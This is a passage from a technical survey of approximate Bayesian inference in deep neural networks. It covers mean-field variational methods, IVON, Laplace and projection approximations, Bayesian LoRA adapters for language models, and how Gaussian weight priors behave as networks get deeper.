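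Ordinary networks have a related problem called over-pruning, which Trippe and Turner described in 2017. The optimiser can switch off a hidden unit by concentrating its outgoing weights at zero. The incoming weights then have no effect on the output, so they can return to the prior and stop adding to the divergence. For a unit with 50 incoming weights and one outgoing weight, only the outgoing weight still adds to it. Pruning becomes more common as networks gain surplus units, and smaller models that do not allow it often perform better.

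### Too much variance near the data

Mean-field inference can overestimate predictive variance, even though it underestimates the spread of the weights and has a reputation for overconfidence. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, prove that in Bayesian linear regression with the same prior variance for every weight, its average predictive variance at the training inputs is at least as large as under the exact posterior.

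Suppose a model has $P$ weights with prior variance 1, and every training input points in the same direction, $(1,\dots,1)/\sqrt P$. If the data add a precision (inverse variance) of 100 in that direction, the exact predictive variance there falls to $1/101$. Mean-field inference can use only the precision along each weight's own axis, which is $1+100/P$.

| | Exact variance | Mean-field variance, $P=2$ | Mean-field variance, $P=1{,}024$ |
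|---|---|---|---|
| Along the data | 0.0099 | 0.0196 | 0.911 |
| At right angles to the data | 1 | 0.0196 | 0.911 |

With 1,024 weights, the approximation's mean is exactly right, but its variance barely reflects the data. Lowering the temperature multiplies the mean-field variance by $T$, so $T=0.011$ would correct the predictive variance in the direction of the data. At right angles to the data, the best temperature is 1.1 with 1,024 weights and 51 with two.

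Depth can have a similar effect. In the earlier chain with one weight per layer, 100 observations and noise of 0.1, the exact posterior gives the product of the weights a variance of about 0.0001. Near the balanced point, mean-field inference gives each weight that same variance. These variances add up in the product, so its variance is about twice the exact value with two layers and 20 times the exact value with 20 layers.

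Odgers and colleagues tested different temperatures on real regression data, using 500 fixed non-linear features. The approximation came closest to the exact predictions at a temperature below 1 on ordinary test data, and at higher temperatures, often above 1, on inputs unlike the training data. This offers an explanation for the cold posterior effect that doesn't assume a fault in the prior or likelihood. Their proof does not cover neural networks, where the weights also change the features.

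### Training large networks

The theoretical problems have not prevented good results at scale. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, introduced an optimiser called IVON that resembles Adam, the standard optimiser for language models. Adam keeps a running average of squared gradients for every weight. IVON keeps a running estimate $h_j$ of the curvature and uses it both to scale the steps and to set the standard deviation:

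$$s_j=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda(h_j+\delta)}}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the weight decay, which acts as the prior, and $\lambda$ is normally the number of training examples, $N$. At each step, IVON samples the weights as above and multiplies the gradient of the average loss by $(w_j-m_j)/s_j^2$. On average, this product equals the curvature, so IVON doesn't need to compute second derivatives.

Setting $\lambda=N$ gives the ordinary ELBO, with $T=1$, and a larger $\lambda$ gives a colder posterior, with $T=N/\lambda<1$. Shen and colleagues used $\lambda=N$ except when fine-tuning on small data sets, where a colder posterior could improve and stabilise the short training.

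The next table compares IVON with stochastic gradient descent on a 50-layer residual network for ImageNet and a 110-layer one for CIFAR-100. It gives separate results for using only the mean weights and for averaging 64 sampled networks.

| Network and measure | Gradient descent | IVON, mean weights | IVON, 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 layers, accuracy | 76.6% | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| 50 layers, calibration error | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.022 |
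| 110 layers, accuracy | 74.2% | 75.2% | 75.8% |
| 110 layers, calibration error | 0.137 | 0.136 | 0.030 |

Most of the gain in accuracy remains when predictions use only the mean weights, so it comes from better optimisation rather than from averaging over weights. Averaging mainly improves the predicted probabilities.

Shen and colleagues also trained versions of the language model GPT-2 from scratch. A version with 773 million weights reached a perplexity of 12.6 with IVON, compared with 13.0 with AdamW, a variant of Adam. Averaging more than eight sampled networks improved perplexity further. Training a version with 355 million weights took 44.7 hours with IVON and 37.5 hours with AdamW.

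Ensembling still improves accuracy more than using a single mean-field distribution. On CIFAR-10, a 20-layer network trained with IVON was 92.7 per cent accurate, an ensemble of five ordinary networks 93.6 per cent, and an ensemble of five IVON networks 94.4 per cent. An early version of that IVON ensemble won a 2021 competition that scored methods on how closely they matched the predictions of a reference posterior. The win is some evidence that the ensemble's predictions are close to those of the true posterior, but it is not evidence of this for a single mean-field Gaussian or for GPT-2.

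IVON's results also depend on the initial curvature estimate. The 20-layer network reached 92.7 per cent with an estimate of 0.5 but remained at chance level with 0.001, which makes the initial weights much noisier. Odgers and colleagues used IVON on two small networks and found much wider uncertainty near the data with 512 units per layer than with 16, as their theory would suggest.

In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) varied the temperature from 1 down to $10^{-7}$ on three image data sets. Mean-field methods, including IVON, showed a pronounced cold posterior effect. The 2021 HMC run worked well at $T=1$ on CIFAR-10, which suggests that the mean-field approximation causes at least part of the effect, although the two studies used different networks.

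Kim (2026), in *Large-scale Score-based Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, replaces the ELBO altogether. The score is the gradient of a log density with respect to the weights, and the unknown evidence drops out of it. At each iteration, Kim's method draws weights from the current approximation $q_t$ and adjusts $q$ to reduce

$$\big\|\nabla\log q(w)-\nabla\log p(w\mid D)\big\|^2+\alpha_t\big\|\nabla\log q(w)-\nabla\log q_t(w)\big\|^2.$$

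The second term, whose weight $\alpha_t$ rises from 0 towards 1, keeps each update close to the previous one. Mini-batches can estimate the posterior's score. The convergence proof requires a variational family flexible enough to follow that score, and independent Gaussians are not flexible enough for a deep network.

Kim fine-tuned a 101-layer residual network with 43 million weights and a vision transformer with 305 million, using a prior centred on the pre-trained weights. On four image data sets, error rates were similar to or slightly lower than those with the ELBO, and calibration was better. For the transformer on pet photographs, the error was 7.7 per cent, against 7.9 per cent with the ELBO, and the calibration error was 0.036 against 0.060. Nine of the 14 log-likelihood comparisons, which also covered time-series forecasting, showed statistically significant differences.

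However, these image experiments used a very cold likelihood, because Kim divides the training loss by $10^{-6}$. This counts each image a million times if the loss is a sum over the images, or 500 times if it is an average over 2,000 images. Either way, the results are for a posterior far more concentrated than the one given by Bayes' rule.

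## Approximations that link the layers or treat fewer weights as random

When an approximation treats a network's layers as independent, the weights sampled for a later layer cannot adjust to those sampled for an earlier one. In the two-weight chain described earlier, the data require $w_1w_2\approx1$, so if $w_1$ is sampled as 2, $w_2$ should be near 0.5. An approximation that samples the two weights independently can keep their product near 1 only by confining both to a narrow range. Researchers have tried modelling the dependence between layers, and have also tried fixing most of the weights so that there is less dependence to model.

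### Conditioning each layer on the ones before it

Once $w_1$ is known, finding $w_2$ is ordinary linear regression. With 100 observations and noise of 0.1, $w_2$ has a Gaussian posterior with mean about $1/w_1$ and standard deviation about $0.01/|w_1|$, unless $w_1$ is close to zero. This gives $0.5\pm0.005$ at $w_1=2$ and $1\pm0.01$ at $w_1=1$. The product $w_1w_2$ is $1\pm0.01$ in both cases.

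Ober and Aitchison (2021), in *Global inducing point variational posteriors for Bayesian neural networks*, extend this idea to every layer. For regression with Gaussian noise, the best distribution for the last layer, given all the earlier weights, is the exact posterior of a linear regression from the last hidden layer's outputs to the targets. Hidden layers have no targets, however, and passing the whole training set through the network for every sample would take too long. The method therefore learns a small set of $M$ pseudo-inputs, called inducing points, and a set of pseudo-targets for each layer. It samples a network as follows:

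1. Start with the pseudo-inputs $U_0$.
2. At layer $\ell$, take the hidden outputs $\Phi=\phi(U_{\ell-1})$ that the weights sampled so far produce from the pseudo-inputs. The first layer uses $U_0$ itself.
3. Regress the layer's pseudo-targets on $\Phi$. With $C$ for the prior covariance of a unit's incoming weights, $v$ for its pseudo-targets and $\Lambda$ for their learned precisions, those weights have a Gaussian distribution with
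$$\Sigma=\big(C^{-1}+\Phi^\top\Lambda\Phi\big)^{-1},\qquad \text{mean}=\Sigma\,\Phi^\top\Lambda v .$$
4. Draw the layer's weights, pass the pseudo-inputs and a batch of real data through it, and move to the next layer.

Training adjusts the pseudo-inputs, pseudo-targets and precisions to maximise the ELBO. The inducing points are called "global" because they enter only at the network's input. Older "local" methods learn separate pseudo-inputs for every layer, which leaves the layers independent. With global points, each layer is Gaussian given the earlier ones, but the joint distribution over all layers is not Gaussian, so it can follow a curved ridge in the posterior. For width $N$, $M$ inducing points and batches of $P$ examples, the computation per layer is of order $N^3+MN^2+PN^2$. Total computation grows linearly with depth but steeply with width.

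To isolate the effect of depth, Ober and Aitchison trained deep linear networks on data from a linear model with 5 inputs, one output and 1,000 training points. At a given depth, width and prior, a higher ELBO means a closer approximation to the posterior. For methods with independent layers, the ELBO fell rapidly as the networks became deeper and wider. With global inducing points at the last layer, it fell much more slowly with depth and improved with width. This was true even when the earlier layers' weights were sampled from the prior, because the last layer could adapt to whatever features it received.

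They then trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10 at $T=1$, with 500 inducing points and no data augmentation. The timings come from the same kind of network on handwritten digits.

| Approximation | Accuracy | Log-likelihood | ELBO per image | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent weights | 80.3% | −0.58 | −1.06 | 19 |
| Local inducing points | 79.0% | −0.62 | −0.84 | 33 |
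| Independent weights, global points at last layer | 83.3% | −0.49 | −0.91 | 25 |
| Global inducing points throughout | 86.7% | −0.40 | −0.68 | 65 |

Linking all the layers improved every measure but took more than three times as long as treating the weights as independent. Linking only the last layer gave about half the gain in accuracy and added six seconds per epoch. Local inducing points had a better ELBO than independent weights but lower accuracy, so a better ELBO did not guarantee better predictions.

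The full method did not scale to the wide layers of an 18-layer residual network, so Ober and Aitchison used global inducing points only at the last layer. They also used data augmentation and reduced the penalty term by a factor of 20. Accuracy rose from 87.5 per cent with independent weights to 92.4 per cent, but because of the reduced penalty, neither figure measures the accuracy of the ordinary posterior.

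### The Laplace approximation in a deep network

The Laplace approximation can start from an already trained network, because training with weight decay finds a peak $\hat w$ of the posterior. As Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues explain in *Laplace Redux* (2021), the only extra step is to compute the curvature at $\hat w$. The same calculation estimates the evidence, so users can choose a prior variance without validation data. Software such as *laplax* (2025) automates much of the work.

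Most implementations replace the exact second derivatives with the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix,

$$G=\sum_n J_n^\top H_n J_n,$$

where $J_n$ contains the derivatives of the network's outputs for example $n$ with respect to the weights, and $H_n$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. They also usually replace the network itself with a straight-line approximation when making predictions:

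$$f_{\text{lin}}(x,w)=f(x,\hat w)+J(x)(w-\hat w).$$

This second replacement matters a great deal on a curved ridge. In the two-weight chain, the Gauss–Newton version has a standard deviation of 1 along the ridge at $(1,1)$. Passing its draws through the original network gives an average prediction of about 0.5, while the observed value is 1. In the linearised network, adding an amount to $w_1$ and subtracting it from $w_2$ leaves the prediction unchanged, so the prediction is 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.01, close to the exact answer.

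The covariance matrix is the main obstacle in large networks. For 11.2 million weights it has about $1.25\times10^{14}$ entries, or 500 terabytes at four bytes each. The remedy that uses the least memory keeps only the diagonal. Kronecker factoring keeps correlations within each layer, compressed into two smaller matrices, but ignores those between layers, a fault that global inducing points correct.

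### Keeping the training predictions fixed

Ignoring correlations between weights does the most harm when a network has many more weights than training examples. Many directions in weight space then leave the training predictions unchanged, but an axis-aligned Gaussian, which treats the weights as independent, cannot cover those directions without also spreading into others that worsen the fit. Averaging predictions over this Gaussian can therefore give worse results than using the trained network alone, even on the training data.

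In 2024, Miani and colleagues proposed removing the harmful part of every random draw. Their approximation is $\mathcal N(\hat w,\ \alpha^{-1}\Pi)$, where $\alpha$ is the prior precision and $\Pi$ projects onto the null space of $G$, the directions that leave all linearised training predictions unchanged. In the two-weight chain, the projection turns a random change $(a,b)$ into $\big(\tfrac{a-b}{2},\tfrac{b-a}{2}\big)$, whose entries cancel in the linearised prediction.

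Computing $\Pi$ directly would require inverting a matrix with one row for every output of every training example, which is 500,000 rows for CIFAR-10. The algorithm instead takes one batch at a time and removes the part of the draw that would alter that batch's predictions. A later correction can partly undo an earlier one, so the algorithm cycles through the batches repeatedly, and the result converges to the full projection. When weights greatly outnumber training outputs, each cycle takes about as much computation as an epoch of training.

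On the CIFAR-10 test set, the projection method had the same accuracy (89.4 per cent) and log-likelihood (−0.422) as the trained network, while diagonal Laplace reduced them to 87.2 per cent and −0.465. The projection method helped with recognising unfamiliar inputs. Miani and colleagues trained a network with 4 million weights on photographs of faces, held out some groups, and used predictive variance to detect them. For bald people, the AUROC was 0.54 with diagonal Laplace, 0.71 with a deep ensemble, 0.80 with a low-rank Laplace approximation that keeps correlations, and 0.81 with the projection method. Most of the improvement over diagonal Laplace therefore came from modelling correlations in some form.

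For networks with many outputs, a version that needs less computation preserves each training example's loss instead of every output. Miani and colleagues applied it to a vision transformer with 28 million weights, trained on ImageNet. Calibration error fell from 0.136 to 0.107, but accuracy also fell, from 72.6 to 71.6 per cent, and log-likelihood fell from −1.358 to −1.427. The projection is also designed for data with little noise. With noisy targets, the exact posterior remains uncertain at the training points, while the projected posterior has no variance there.

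### Making only some weights random

Treating fewer weights as random makes a full covariance matrix practical. In *Bayesian Deep Learning via Subnetwork Inference*, Daxberger, Nalisnick and colleagues (2020) train the whole network, choose under 1 per cent of the weights, and fit a Laplace approximation that includes all the correlations among them. The other weights stay at their trained values. Restricting the matrix to 1 per cent of the weights reduces its storage by a factor of 10,000 and the time to invert it by a factor of a million. The researchers choose the weights so that the resulting posterior, with the rest fixed, is as close as possible to the posterior over all the weights. They ignore correlations when making this choice, and found that this does much less harm than ignoring them in the final approximation.

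Making only the last layer random is simpler still. The output is linear in those weights, so with Gaussian noise their posterior can be computed exactly. But Sharma and colleagues point out that a Gaussian last layer always gives a Gaussian prediction in regression. Such a prediction cannot represent, for example, two well-separated likely values for the same input.

Randomness earlier in the network removes this limit. Sharma and colleagues proved that $n$ random biases are enough for an $n$-dimensional prediction, provided they come before the last layer and the deterministic part of the network is wide enough. For one output, this works the way programmers simulate random numbers. The random bias supplies a Gaussian draw, and the fixed weights convert it into a uniform number between 0 and 1 and then into the corresponding quantile of the target's distribution at input $x$. The result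 covers any conditional distribution that a continuous function can generate from Gaussian noise.

The theorem is about what a network can represent. It does not show that training will find suitable weights, or that the randomness will represent uncertainty that shrinks with more data rather than noise in the targets. The experiments are better evidence of practical value. On CIFAR-100, with a 28-layer residual network and mean-field inference, making every weight random reduced accuracy from 79.3 to 77.7 per cent and log-likelihood from −0.862 to −0.944. Making only the last block and output layer random gave 79.0 per cent and −0.834. With Laplace approximations on CIFAR-10, a network with random input and output layers slightly outperformed a fully random one with 900 times as many random weights. It also outperformed a subnetwork with a full covariance matrix.

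Daxberger and colleagues present the subnetwork as an approximation to the whole network's posterior predictive, whereas Sharma and colleagues say that their partly random networks do not approximate it, and judge them only by their predictions. Sharma and colleagues' description fits the mathematics better when the random weights are chosen in advance, because fixing a weight at its trained value treats it as certain. Subnetwork inference compensates for the missing uncertainty by increasing the prior variance of the random weights, a hundredfold if they make up 1 per cent of the network. This may restore the right overall variance, but it also changes the prior.

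Ober (2022), in *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models*, found that models sometimes overfit severely when they optimise most of their weights against the evidence and use Bayesian inference only for a final part. He concluded that it is better to infer as many of the weights as possible. This warning applies most directly to models that train both parts together, and less to those that add uncertainty to an already trained network.

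### Partial trace-class networks

Someone who makes only a few weights random has to decide which ones. An ordinary Gaussian prior gives no guidance, since it treats the units in a layer as interchangeable. A trace-class prior ranks them. In *Partial Trace-Class Bayesian Neural Networks*, Carter and Sell (2025) give the weight from unit $j$ to unit $i$ of the next layer the distribution

$$w_{ij}\sim\mathcal N\!\left(0,\frac{\sigma^2}{(ij)^{\alpha}}\right),\qquad \alpha>1 .$$

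With $\alpha=2$, the weight between the tenth units of two layers has a ten-thousandth of the variance of the weight between the first units. The sum of the variances is finite however wide the layers are, which is what "trace-class" means. Under this prior, swapping two units changes the prior density, so reordered copies of a network no longer all have the same posterior density.

Carter and Sell train a network, rank its units by the size of their incoming weights and biases, and test three designs. The first makes the top-ranked units in every layer random, together with the weights between them. The second makes only some output weights random. The third adds the output of a small network whose weights are all random to the output of the trained one. On a network with two hidden layers of 50 units each and 2,701 weights, each design had either 13 or 46 random weights.

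The task was to recover a sine curve from 100 noisy points. The first design's intervals contained the true curve about as often as the fully random network's, but it produced independent samples at about the same rate. It produced 4.1 per second with 46 random weights and 3.1 with 13, compared with 3.8 for the fully random network. The small side network, with 13 random weights, produced 23.7 per second, but its intervals were somewhat less reliable. On a data set of abalone ages, the side networks were overconfident, while either of the other designs with 46 random weights gave almost the same results as a fully random network.

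The results on CIFAR-10 were less encouraging, and none of the partial designs improved on the trained network they started from. The trained network had a log-likelihood of −1.30, the partial designs scored between −1.34 and −1.96, and the fully random network scored −2.09, not far above the −2.30 that comes from giving all ten classes equal probability. Sampling took about 8 minutes for the output-layer design and more than 7 hours for the full network.

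### Bayesian adapters for language models

Language models already come with a natural small set of weights to treat as random. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, fine-tunes a model by leaving each pre-trained matrix $W_0$ fixed and learning a correction:

$$W=W_0+BA .$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With rank 8, $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, so the correction uses only 65,536 weights. A Bayesian adapter puts a distribution over some or all of these and, like the Llama 3 experiment described earlier, leaves most of a very deep network fixed.

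*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compares several designs. Laplace-LoRA fits a Gaussian around a trained adapter. BLoB learns an independent Gaussian for every entry of $A$ during fine-tuning. ScalaBL inserts a random diagonal matrix between $B$ and $A$, so at rank 8 it needs only eight random numbers per adapted matrix. TFB takes a trained adapter and searches for the largest noise level that keeps its performance on a reference dataset within a chosen tolerance.

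*BaLoRA* (2026) makes the noise in $A$ depend on the input but keeps the average output the same as ordinary LoRA's, so users who need only the average can merge the adapter into the model without adding computation. *BaRA* (2026) lets the rank vary with the input, whereas earlier Bayesian adapters generally fixed it beforehand.

*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) also uses inducing variables. Each adapter matrix depends on a small random matrix, 9 by 9 in the main experiments, whose distribution the method learns. The number of trainable parameters increases from 4.48 million to 4.9 million, and training takes about 1.2 times as long. The random matrices are independent of one another, so, unlike global inducing points, they do not link the layers.

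The next table shows their results for Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion weights, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Temperature scaling is a non-Bayesian method that adjusts a trained model's confidence with one number fitted to validation data. It is unrelated to the temperature of a posterior.

| Method | WinoGrande (small), calibration error | WinoGrande (small), log-likelihood | ARC-Challenge, calibration error | ARC-Challenge, log-likelihood |
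|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 0.308 | −2.75 | 0.261 | −1.64 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.128 | −0.68 | 0.046 | −0.90 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.078 | −0.66 | 0.075 | −0.86 |
| BLoB | 0.094 | −0.63 | 0.096 | −0.78 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 0.049 | −0.79 | 0.092 | −0.77 |

Every method greatly improved on ordinary LoRA, but no Bayesian adapter was best on all four measures, and temperature scaling achieved most of the improvement. Temperature scaling helped much less on a harder task, when Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 14 billion weights on mathematics problems. It raised the log-likelihood from −2.17 to −1.96, while Bayesian-LoRA raised it to −0.51.

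Samplawski and colleagues argue that the usual question sets are a poor test because the models already answer most of the questions correctly before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a Qwen3 model raised its accuracy on ARC-Challenge only from 91.2 to 91.8 per cent. On a similar set, temperature scaling did about as well as BLoB and TFB for models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. On WinoGrande, Bayesian adapters gave better predicted probabilities when training data were scarce, but the advantage disappeared as the training set grew. Most of these adapters also need ten passes through the model for each prediction, compared with one for temperature scaling.

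The clearest benefit came from using the model's uncertainty to choose which examples to label. The task was to match a plotted curve to one of four equations, starting with 10 labelled examples and adding 10 at a time. All the Bayesian adapters except Laplace-LoRA achieved better log-likelihoods than ordinary fine-tuning, and ScalaBL, which treats the fewest numbers as random, did especially well. Samplawski and colleagues suspect that Laplace-LoRA failed because so few examples gave a poor estimate of the curvature.

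## What Gaussian weight priors imply as layers are added

Most of the methods described so far start from a prior of independent Gaussian weights centred on zero. Although this prior allows every weight setting, in a deep network it can put almost all its probability on functions with tiny outputs, huge outputs, or nearly the same output for every input.

### How large the outputs are

*Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) gives every weight leaving a layer of $N$ units a prior variance of $\sigma_w^2/N$ and every bias a variance of $\sigma_b^2$. Dividing by $N$ stops the weighted sums passed to the next layer from growing with the width.

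Let $q_\ell$ be the prior variance of a weighted sum, including its bias, computed from the units of hidden layer $\ell$, and let $q_0$ be the variance of the sums entering the first hidden layer. The weights are independent with mean zero, so the variances of the $N$ terms add up to $\sigma_w^2$ times a unit's average squared output. For a ReLU unit, that average is $q_{\ell-1}/2$, because its input is equally likely to be positive or negative and the unit replaces the negative half with zero. Therefore

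$$q_\ell=\frac{\sigma_w^2}{2}\,q_{\ell-1}+\sigma_b^2 .$$

This argument uses only symmetry, so it holds at any width.

Without biases, each layer multiplies the variance by $\sigma_w^2/2$. At $\sigma_w^2=1$, 20 layers multiply it by $2^{-20}$, so the variance shrinks about a millionfold and the typical output about a thousandfold. If every weight instead has variance 1 regardless of the width $N$, then $\sigma_w^2=N$. With 50 units per layer, the variance grows 25-fold at each layer and by a factor of about $9\times10^{27}$ over 20 layers. With outputs that large, softmax would assign nearly all the probability to a single class.

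Biases can restore the size of the outputs but not their dependence on the input. With $\sigma_w^2=\sigma_b^2=1$, the output variance settles at 2. But the biases are the same for every input, so they cancel when we compare the outputs for two inputs, and the expected squared difference still falls by at least half at every layer. After 20 layers, a typical network outputs nearly the same random value for every input.

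### How different inputs become alike

Setting $\sigma_w^2=2$ without biases keeps the variance constant at any depth, but the outputs for different inputs still become more alike. In a wide network, the sums for two inputs are jointly Gaussian. If their correlation is $c$ before a ReLU layer, then after it the correlation is

$$g(c)=\frac1\pi\Big[\sqrt{1-c^2}+c\,\big(\pi-\arccos c\big)\Big].$$

The correlation between two orthogonal inputs starts at $c=0$ and rises to 0.32, 0.49 and 0.60 after one, two and three layers. This happens because ReLU outputs are never negative, so even orthogonal inputs produce hidden outputs with the same positive average. The next layer's weights act on that shared part in the same way for both inputs.

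Residual connections slow this down, because each block passes on its input along with the new layer's output. If the added branch is a single ReLU layer with random weights, the new correlation is a weighted average of the old one and $g(c)$:

$$c_\ell=\frac{c_{\ell-1}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{2}\,g(c_{\ell-1})}{1+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{2}},\qquad q_\ell=\Big(1+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{2}\Big)q_{\ell-1}.$$

The table follows two orthogonal inputs through plain and residual networks.

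| Layers or blocks | Plain, $\sigma_w^2=2$ | Residual, $\sigma_w^2=2$ | Residual, $\sigma_w^2=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.25 |

At $\sigma_w^2=2$, the residual network's variance doubles at every block, so it grows a millionfold over 20 blocks. Reducing the branch variance to 0.1 limits the growth to a factor of 2.7 and also keeps the inputs much more distinct.

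### Deep Gaussian processes

In *Avoiding pathologies in very deep networks* (2014), Duvenaud, Rippel and colleagues found a similar problem in deep Gaussian processes. These models feed the output of each function drawn from a Gaussian process into the next. They are equivalent to networks that alternate infinitely wide layers with narrow ones.

When every function has one input and one output, the slope of the composition is the product of the functions' slopes, which are independent Gaussians. Even if we scale them so that the average size of the product stays at 1 at any depth, the geometric mean of its size falls by about a third with each layer, to about 0.0003 after 20 layers. The function is nearly flat almost everywhere, except for a few very steep jumps that keep the average up.

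With several inputs and outputs, the composition responds more and more to only one direction of change in the input as layers are added. This pattern was already clear with six layers of five-dimensional functions. A prior that favors such functions is a poor starting point for a decision that depends on two or more properties of the input.

Width largely prevents this particular collapse. In simulations with more than 100 dimensions per layer, Duvenaud and colleagues found that the functions kept responding to many input directions for hundreds of layers. Width does not stop ReLU correlations from rising, since the formula for $g(c)$ already assumes very wide layers. For narrow deep Gaussian processes, Duvenaud and colleagues recommend connecting the original input to every layer, as Neal suggested in his thesis.

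### The infinite-width limit

Neal showed in the 1990s that the prior of a network with one hidden layer approaches a Gaussian process as the layer widens. Lee and colleagues extended the result to any number of layers. Each sum in a wide network has many independent terms, so the central limit theorem makes it Gaussian. The sums for any finite set of inputs are also jointly Gaussian, which is the definition of a Gaussian process. The variance and correlation recursions give its covariance function, or kernel, $K(x,x')$.

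For regression with noise variance $\sigma^2$ and training targets $y$, the average prediction at a new input $x_*$ has a closed form:

$$\bar f(x_*)=K_{*}\,(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}y .$$

Here $K$ contains the kernel values for all pairs of training inputs, and $K_*$ contains those between $x_*$ and the training inputs. A similar formula gives the predictive variance. Sampling is unnecessary, and extra layers only add steps to calculating the kernel. The main difficulty is the size of $K$, which has 2.5 billion entries for 50,000 training images.

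Fully connected networks trained by gradient descent came closer to the Gaussian process in accuracy as they widened, in tests on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 that treated class labels as regression targets. The Gaussian process usually did better than the finite networks.

A network in the infinite-width limit cannot learn features. With infinitely many hidden units, each one needs to change only infinitesimally for the output to fit the data, so the kernel measures the similarity of two inputs the same way after training as before. The network's outputs also become independent of one another, even though they share hidden units, so data about one output carry no information about the others.

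A badly scaled kernel can therefore keep predictions far from the data. Suppose we observe a target of 1 a hundred times at the same input, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. The average prediction is 0.9999 with a prior variance of 1, but 0.009 with the variance of $2^{-20}$ that 20 layers produce at $\sigma_w^2=1$.

High correlation does less damage at this depth. Suppose two inputs have outputs with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.95, and we observe $+1$ at one and $-1$ at the other, once each with the same noise. The Gaussian process predicts $+0.83$ and $-0.83$, so two observations can largely override even a prior that strongly favours equal outputs.

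### What finite networks retain

Finite networks can adapt more than this limit allows. *Depth induces scale-averaging in overparameterized linear Bayesian neural networks* (Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2021) studies deep linear networks, in which extra layers change the prior but not the set of functions the network can represent.

Consider such a network with one output, and hold fixed all the weights after the first layer. The output is then a draw from a Gaussian process with kernel $\lambda\,x\cdot x'/d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $\lambda$ measures how strongly the later layers amplify the signal. Since those layers are random too, the full prior is a mixture of Gaussian processes with different scales. For $L$ hidden layers of width $N$ and weight variance $1/N$, the scale $\lambda$ has mean 1 and variance

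$$\Big(1+\frac2N\Big)^{L}-1 .$$

With 50 units per layer, this is 0.04 for one hidden layer and 1.19 for 20. With 1,000 units per layer, it is 0.04 even for 20 layers. The range of scales grows as layers are added and shrinks as they are made wider, until only one scale remains in the infinite-width limit. This mixing of scales also gives the outputs heavier tails than a Gaussian.

The posterior gives more weight to scales that make the observed targets more probable, and averages the corresponding Gaussian-process predictions. A finite network can therefore partly correct a badly chosen scale, which the infinite-width limit cannot do. With several outputs, $\lambda$ becomes a matrix, so the network can also learn how the outputs vary together.

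These benefits have limits. As the assumed noise approaches zero, the average prediction becomes the same at every depth, and the scale affects only the uncertainty. For a fixed data set, the first layer's features change only by order $1/N$, though the change can remain substantial if the training set grows with the width. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan caution that their method would be hard to extend to non-linear networks.

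*Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks* (2022) likewise finds that adding a hidden layer makes predictions away from the training data depend on that data in ways an ordinary linear model cannot reproduce.

### Draws from the prior of a 20-layer network

In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) drew every weight of a 20-layer residual network from a standard Gaussian prior and averaged the network's predicted class probabilities over the CIFAR-10 training images. A typical draw gave high probability to the same few classes for every image, so the prior puts most of its probability on functions that barely distinguish one image from another. These classes differed between draws, so the average over 100 draws was close to uniform across classes.

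He scaling, which corresponds to $\sigma_w^2=2$, did not solve the problem, either with unit-variance biases or with biases very close to zero. Individual draws still concentrated on the same classes for all images. This may be because, under the recursions, He scaling stabilises the variance but lets correlations rise. The recursions are only a rough guide here because they describe plain fully connected networks without normalisation layers.

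The same difficulty arose when Wenzel and colleagues generated artificial data from a small network with ten units per layer. When the weights had a standard deviation of 1, all the outputs fell in one class. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the outputs depended little on the inputs.

They suggested that unsuitable priors contribute to the cold posterior effect, and that the problem grows with depth. Changing the prior variance did not remove the effect in the residual network, so they called for new kinds of prior. One later response is to tune the weight prior until the network behaves like a chosen Gaussian process.

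### Why the posterior can still be good

Izmailov and colleagues tested how the prior's scale affects predictions. For each of several prior variances, they ran one HMC chain of 40 samples on each of CIFAR-10 and the film reviews. Very small variances reduced performance, but a wide range of larger ones worked well, and HMC beat an ordinary trained network at every variance they tried. They concluded that architecture does more than the weight prior to determine which functions are plausible.

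This does not directly contradict the other variance test, which measured whether cooling the posterior improves predictions rather than how well $T=1$ performs. The 2020 experiments on CIFAR-10 also used data augmentation, which Izmailov and colleagues identify as the main cause of the cold posterior effect.

They offer a possible explanation for the insensitivity to large variances. A wide prior favours very confident networks, and once probabilities are near 0 or 1, larger weights hardly change them. The average of these networks' predictions can still be well calibrated. For example, if seven of ten sampled networks give a class a probability of 0.99 and the other three give it 0.01, the average is about 0.70.

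A more general reason is that a large data set can overturn even an extreme prior preference. With ten equally common classes, a classifier that ignores the image does best by giving each class a probability of 0.1, for a log-likelihood of −2.30 per image. A network that averages −0.30 gains 2.0 per image, or about 82,000 over the 40,960 training images in the HMC run. Networks that fit this well therefore dominate the posterior unless their total prior probability is below roughly $e^{-82{,}000}$. Duvenaud, Rippel and colleagues (2014) point out in *Analyzing Priors on Deep Networks* that a Bayesian network cannot learn functions whose prior probability vanishes, so the prior still matters.

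Functions that agree on the training images but differ elsewhere fit the data equally well, so their relative posterior probability depends only on the prior. Random draws from the prior reveal little about how it weights these functions, because hardly any draws fit the training data. The near-constant functions that Wenzel and colleagues found are therefore a fair criticism of the prior as a description of our beliefs before seeing data, but weak evidence about the quality of the posterior.

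### Weights that look like the prior

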